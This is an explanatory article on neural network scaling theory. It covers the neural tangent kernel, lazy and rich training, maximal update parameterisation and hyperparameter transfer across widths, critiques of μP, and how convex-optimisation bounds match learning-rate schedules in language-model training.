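$$\frac{df(x)}{dt}=-\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,\left[f(x_i)-y_i\right],\qquad K(x,x')=\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta_0)$$

*K* is the neural tangent kernel, and it measures how much a correction for one input affects the output for another. If there is a single training example *x*<sub>1</sub>, and *K*(*x*, *x*<sub>1</sub>) is half of *K*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>1</sub>), correcting an error of 1 on *x*<sub>1</sub> moves the output for *x* by 0.5. The linearised network is therefore a kernel method.

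In an ordinary network the kernel changes during training. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) proved in *Neural Tangent Kernel* that in the infinite-width limit the kernel approaches a fixed formula and stays constant, so the linear description becomes exact. According to Simon and colleagues, theorists can use the kernel to predict accurately how well a linearised network will do on new data.

### Dividing by √n or by n

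The kernel stays constant because each weight in a very wide network has to change very little. For example, a network might have one input, set to 1, and *n* = 10,000 hidden units without a nonlinear function. Hidden unit *i* multiplies the input by *w<sub>i</sub>*, and the output is the sum of the products *a<sub>i</sub>w<sub>i</sub>*, divided by √*n*. All the weights start out random, with a typical size of 1.

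Suppose one gradient step raises the output by 2. Each of the 10,000 units can contribute through both of its weights, so moving every weight by about 0.01 in the helpful direction raises the output by 10,000 × 2 × 0.01 / 100 = 2. If the sum is divided by *n* instead of √*n*, every weight has to move by about 1 to produce the same rise.

| | Divide by √*n* | Divide by *n* |
|---|---|---|
| Typical starting output | ±1 | ±0.01 |
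| Movement of each weight | 1% of its typical size | 100% of its typical size |
| Change in the kernel | less than 0.1% | doubles |

The hidden units' responses to an input are the network's features. In the first case, called lazy training, the features stay almost as random as they started. In the second, called rich training, they change, even when *n* goes to infinity. Infinite width therefore doesn't by itself rule out feature learning.

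Simon and colleagues show that one finite network can behave either way. They trained a network of 200 hidden units to imitate one with three, and varied only a number that multiplies the output. With a multiplier of 30, the weights moved very little even though the error fell. With a multiplier of 0.1, the weights grew and gathered around the smaller network's three directions.

### Where the first limit goes wrong

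A fixed kernel can't learn which parts of the input matter. In the earlier example of house prices that depend on a single score, it compares houses the same way throughout training. Simon and colleagues cite experiments and analyses from 2020 and 2022 in which predictions from linearised networks overestimated how much data real networks need. Lawrence Chan, who reviewed their paper, also points out that fairly small networks have outperformed their own tangent kernels.

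Language models begin by looking up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. In the lazy limit, embeddings would keep essentially their random starting values. Kalra and Barkeshli (2026), in *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate*, froze the embeddings at those values and trained the other layers. The later layers didn't make up for the frozen embeddings, and the models did worse. This is only an approximate test of the limit, because freezing also removes the tiny changes that lazy training uses.

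The tangent kernel may do better when a model has already learned its features. Simon and colleagues mention recent evidence that fine-tuning a language model, which means training an existing model a little further, is close to linear.

### Maximal update parameterisation

The rich limit is the basis of maximal update parameterisation (μP). A parameterisation is a set of rules for scaling a network's starting weights and learning rates as it gets wider. μP is designed so that each update changes a layer's features by the same amount at every width.

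Suppose a hidden unit receives inputs of size 1, and the optimiser is Adam, which moves each weight by roughly the learning rate regardless of the size of its gradient. With a learning rate of 0.001, one step can change the unit's weighted sum by 0.256 if it has 256 inputs and by 8.2 if it has 8,192. Dividing the learning rate by the width, which is the number of inputs, removes this growth. Embeddings don't need this correction because looking up a token doesn't involve a sum over the width. If an engineer uses one learning rate for the whole network and lowers it to suit the hidden layers, the embeddings learn 32 times more slowly at width 8,192 than at width 256.

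Under μP with Adam, doubling the width has these effects:

| Part of the network | Variance of the starting weights | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | unchanged | unchanged |
| Hidden layers | halves | halves |
| Output layer | falls to a quarter | halves |

When a network's width doubles, the usual parameterisation halves the initial variance of the output layer's weights and keeps one learning rate for all layers. Attention scores how relevant one word is to another by taking the dot product of two vectors of length *d*. μP also divides this score by *d* instead of the usual √*d*, because the dot product grows in proportion to *d* once training has made the vectors correlated.

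A simpler problem shows why the best learning rate should then approach a fixed value as the network widens. Suppose we add up *n* independent random numbers of typical size 1 and want to multiply the total by a constant *c* so that its typical size is also 1. The right *c* is 0.1 for 100 numbers and 0.01 for 10,000. If we write *c* as α/√*n*, the right α is 1 in both cases, so we can find it with a small *n* and reuse it for a large one. Training under μP similarly approaches a definite limit as width grows. If a small network and a large one are both close enough to that limit, they should have nearly the same best learning rate.

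In *Tensor Programs V*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2022) tested this on networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs. With the usual parameterisation, the best learning rate changed about tenfold between widths of 256 and 8,192. With μP, the best rate for a width of 128 was also the best for 8,192.

They then used small language models to tune large ones:

| Large model | Small model | Loss with transferred settings | Loss with published settings |
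|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large, 350 million weights | 13 million weights | 1.683 | 1.731 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion weights | 40 million weights | 1.98 | 2.03 |

For BERT-large, trying 256 combinations of settings on a small model took about as much compute as fully training the large model once. For GPT-3, tuning took 7% as much compute as training the final model, which performed about as well as the published 13-billion-weight GPT-3.

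Yang and colleagues report two flaws in their GPT-3 comparison. They retrained the original as a baseline but mistakenly gave it a different type of attention. They also trained the μP model at higher numerical precision to stop it from diverging, so its advantage can't be attributed entirely to better settings. A comparison on translation is cleaner. With the same computing budget, tuning a model a tenth of the size gave a median score of 35.33 on BLEU, a measure of similarity to human translations, compared with 35.00 for tuning the full model directly. Copying settings between sizes without μP made training diverge.

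Weight decay and dropout don't transfer because they control overfitting, so their best values depend on the amount of data as well as the size of the model. The small model also can't be too narrow, and Yang and colleagues suggest a minimum width of about 256.

### Does the limit explain the transfer?

For transfer to save money, the small model must be wide enough that its best learning rate has stopped changing with width. It must also be narrow enough that a wider model would do much better, or nobody would need the large one. Yang and colleagues found widths that met both conditions but didn't know why such widths exist, which they called "a theoretical puzzle".

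Ghosh, Wu and Bietti (2025), in *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer*, point out that the theory implies that the best learning rate will settle as width grows, but not how soon. They trained two-layer networks with μP on an artificial problem and found that a learning rate tuned at widths up to 8,192 would be clearly too far from the best one for wider networks.

They also work out how quickly the error in the learning rate must shrink with width for transfer to beat direct tuning. Suppose the gap between the loss at width *n* and the loss at infinite width shrinks like *n*<sup>−α</sup>, and the error in the learning rate shrinks like *n*<sup>−β</sup>. Near its lowest point, the curve of loss against learning rate is roughly a parabola, so the extra loss from a slightly wrong rate shrinks like *n*<sup>−2β</sup>. In the long run, transfer beats direct tuning only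 if 2β is greater than α, which μP does not guarantee. If α and β are both 1, quadrupling the width divides the loss gap by 4 and the extra loss by 16. If α is 1 but β is ½, it divides both by 4, and transfer has no lasting advantage.

Ghosh and colleagues suspect that a few directions in the space of weights account for most of the learning and behave similarly at every width. These directions would determine the best learning rate, while the many others would explain why wider models do better. In Llama-style language models, the improvement from the leading directions was roughly the same at each width, while the improvement from the rest grew with width. The pattern was weaker with Muon, a newer optimiser, which spreads the improvement over many more directions, so even if the explanation is right, it may not apply to every way of training.

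### Other scalings that also transfer

Yang and colleagues had argued that μP should be the only parameterisation that allows transfer across widths. Everett, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers*, tested this by training tens of thousands of language models, the largest with 26.8 billion weights. They compared four parameterisations, including μP, the usual one and one based on the tangent kernel. With suitable learning rates for each layer, all four allowed transfer, although the best rate still drifted somewhat in the fourth, known as mean-field. These are the losses of the largest models with Adam:

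| Parameterisation | One learning rate | Tuned rate for each type of layer |
|---|---|---|
| Usual | 2.625 | 2.572 |
| Tangent kernel | 2.592 | 2.591 |
| μP | 2.727 | 2.599 |
| Mean-field | 2.638 | 2.633 |

The usual parameterisation did best once each type of layer had its own learning rate. With 15.3 billion weights, it beat a μP model with 26.8 billion. Everett and colleagues think the 2022 comparison favoured μP because μP had separate learning rates and tuned constants, while the usual parameterisation had a single learning rate. A similar comparison in their table also makes μP look better, with a loss of 2.599 against 2.625 for the usual parameterisation.

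Everett and colleagues also checked μP's assumption that weight updates line up fully with a layer's inputs. They measured alignment as an exponent, from 0.5 for none to 1 for full, and it never went above 0.8 in the ordinary hidden layers. In a layer of width 4,096, an exponent of 0.8 makes a sum grow to about 780 times the size of one term, compared with 4,096 times at full alignment and 64 times at none. Although the full-alignment assumption was inaccurate for these networks, learning rates derived from it transferred well with Adam. Rates derived from no alignment transferred less well, because in most of the models the best base rate kept falling as width increased.

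The disagreement with Yang and colleagues is also smaller than it looks. Like μP, the best-performing recipe keeps the embedding learning rate the same at every width and divides the hidden and output learning rates by the width. It differs from μP mainly in the initial size of the output weights.

Kalra and Barkeshli narrowed the cause further with models of up to about a billion weights. They started from a version of the usual parameterisation that divides every learning rate by the width. This version differs from μP in four ways, and they tried all 16 combinations. Raising the embedding learning rate to μP's level was enough to match μP, and lowering it in μP brought back the training instability of the usual version. They ran each setting only once, on one data set, so smaller effects could be noise.

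Yang and colleagues warned in 2022 that, in wide models, a learning rate low enough for the other layers would barely train the embeddings. Their theory was right about the embedding layer, but engineers who use Adam may not need most of its other rules.

### Could a toy model have produced the same rules?

Chan had said that a simple toy model was enough to find rules like μP, and *Tensor Programs V* itself contains one. A network with one input and no nonlinear function has input weights *u<sub>i</sub>* of typical size 1 and output weights *v<sub>i</sub>* of typical size 1/√*n*, and its output is the sum of the products *u<sub>i</sub>v<sub>i</sub>*. One gradient step with a learning rate of 1 adds θ*u<sub>i</sub>* to each output weight and θ*v<sub>i</sub>* to each input weight, where θ depends on the error. The new output includes the term

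$$\theta\,(u_1^2+u_2^2+\cdots+u_n^2)\approx\theta n$$

With θ = 0.1 and *n* = 10,000, this one step changes the output by about 1,000. The input weights in the toy model also learn too slowly under the usual rules, moving by only about 0.001 each while the output weights move by 0.1. For plain gradient descent, μP starts the output weights at a typical size of 1/*n*, divides their learning rate by *n* and multiplies the input weights' rate by *n*. The same step then changes the output by about 0.2. μP's rules for Adam are different.

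This supports Chan's point, especially since the first layer's learning rate accounts for most of μP's advantage in Kalra and Barkeshli's experiments. But the toy model covers only one step of a linear network, whereas the full theory covers any fixed number of steps in many architectures. Yang and colleagues also had the full theory before they wrote up this example, so the example doesn't show that anyone would have found the rules without the theory.

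Chan soon partly revised his view. He had thought of μP as the work of one brilliant person, Greg Yang, but learned that it grew out of earlier research at Google on how signals pass through very wide random networks. He now saw it as part of a research tradition with several years of accumulated results and predictions that held in practice, and he said he would recommend it to mathematically minded newcomers. He still thought the tangent kernel was a poor account of how networks learn, and he thought nothing in the infinite-width work explained why networks that can memorise random labels generalise from real ones.

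### Longer training runs

Developers usually train larger models on more data, but the derivation of μP keeps the number of training steps fixed while the width grows. Kalra and Barkeshli found that when they increased the data along with the model, transfer became less robust as they added weight decay.

*On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) reports that one can fit a trend in the best learning rate as the amount of data grows and extrapolate it. Using the predicted rate instead of the true best rate required the equivalent of 2% more training. Finding the predicted rate took less than 20% of the computing power needed to search at full size. The method is empirical and doesn't depend on an infinite-width limit. A laboratory that can do some medium-sized runs therefore has an alternative to μP, though it has no theoretical reason to expect the trend to continue.

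### A convex bound that fits language models

Convex optimization theory does predict how the best learning rate changes with the length of a run, even though the training error of a language model isn't convex. In *The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling for Large Model Training*, Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues (2025) compared language-model training with a bound for convex problems.

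They studied schedules, which are plans for changing the learning rate during a run. The cosine schedule lowers the rate gradually along a curve. Another common schedule keeps the rate constant for most of the run, then lowers it steadily to zero in a phase engineers call the cooldown. The loss typically drops sharply when the cooldown begins.

The bound limits how far the loss after *T* steps can be above the loss at a target point. It depends on the schedule, the distance *D* from the starting weights to the target, and an upper limit *G* on the size of the gradients. With the best constant learning rate it is

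$$\frac{DG}{\sqrt{T}}\sqrt{1+H_{T-1}},\qquad H_{T-1}=1+\frac12+\cdots+\frac{1}{T-1}$$

For 50,000 steps, the second square root is about 3.5, and it keeps growing slowly with *T*. The corresponding value in the bound is about 2.2 for a schedule that spends the last 20% of the run on cooldown, and 2.0 for one that lowers the rate steadily over the whole run. These two values hardly change in longer runs.

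A simple convex problem shows why a cooldown helps. Suppose the loss is |*w*|, so the slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at the minimum. With a learning rate of 0.1, gradient descent that reaches *w* = 0.05 jumps to −0.05 and back again, so the loss stays at 0.05. If the rate falls to 0.01, gradient descent can get within 0.01 of the minimum after a few steps.

Schaipp and colleagues plotted the bound next to the loss of a Llama-type model with 210 million weights. Nobody knows *D* or *G* for such a model, so they compared the shapes of the curves rather than their heights. The bound and the loss both dropped sharply during cooldown, and each ended at a similar value under the two schedules. The bound also implies that the best learning rate is about twice as high for cosine as for the constant schedule with a cooldown, and that it falls in proportion to 1/√*T*. Earlier experiments had found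 both patterns. The match depends on using a bound for the final weights, because a more common bound, for the best weights found at any point in the run, doesn't resemble the loss curves.

They then tested learning rates chosen using the bound. If a developer has tuned the rate for 50,000 steps and decides to train for longer, the bound suggests multiplying it by 0.525 for the additional steps if the total is 100,000, and by 0.375 if it is 200,000. In models with 124 million and 210 million weights, this lowered the final loss by about 0.01 compared with keeping the old rate. To get the same improvement at the old rate, the developer would need about 6% more training in the 100,000-step run and 7.25% more in the 200,000-step run.

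In another test, they predicted that replacing a 20% cooldown with a steady decrease over the whole run would roughly double the best learning rate. Experiments with the smaller model matched this almost exactly, and the change lowered the loss from 2.9660 to 2.9535. These gains are small, but the researchers got them without searching for new learning rates.

The proof also covers only plain gradient descent on random batches, whereas the language models were trained with AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. The bound therefore can't explain why one optimiser does better than another. Schaipp and colleagues did find the drop during cooldown in an image network trained with plain gradient descent, so the drop doesn't depend on AdamW.

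They don't know why the convex theory fits. One clue is that the sharp drop disappears from the bound if they assume the gradients shrink to zero during training. The gradient of |*w*| doesn't shrink near the minimum, and the gradients in a language model may stay large because each batch of text is different. So the theory may fit less because of convexity than because the gradients don't shrink to zero.

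They also cite work suggesting that the error surfaces of neural networks may be close to convex in some respects. A convex function never falls below any of its tangent lines. The proof uses this property only to compare points on the training path with one another and with the target, so the result would hold even if the loss were far from convex elsewhere. Researchers could check whether the property holds along the path by saving a model's weights at many points during a run and testing pairs of them.
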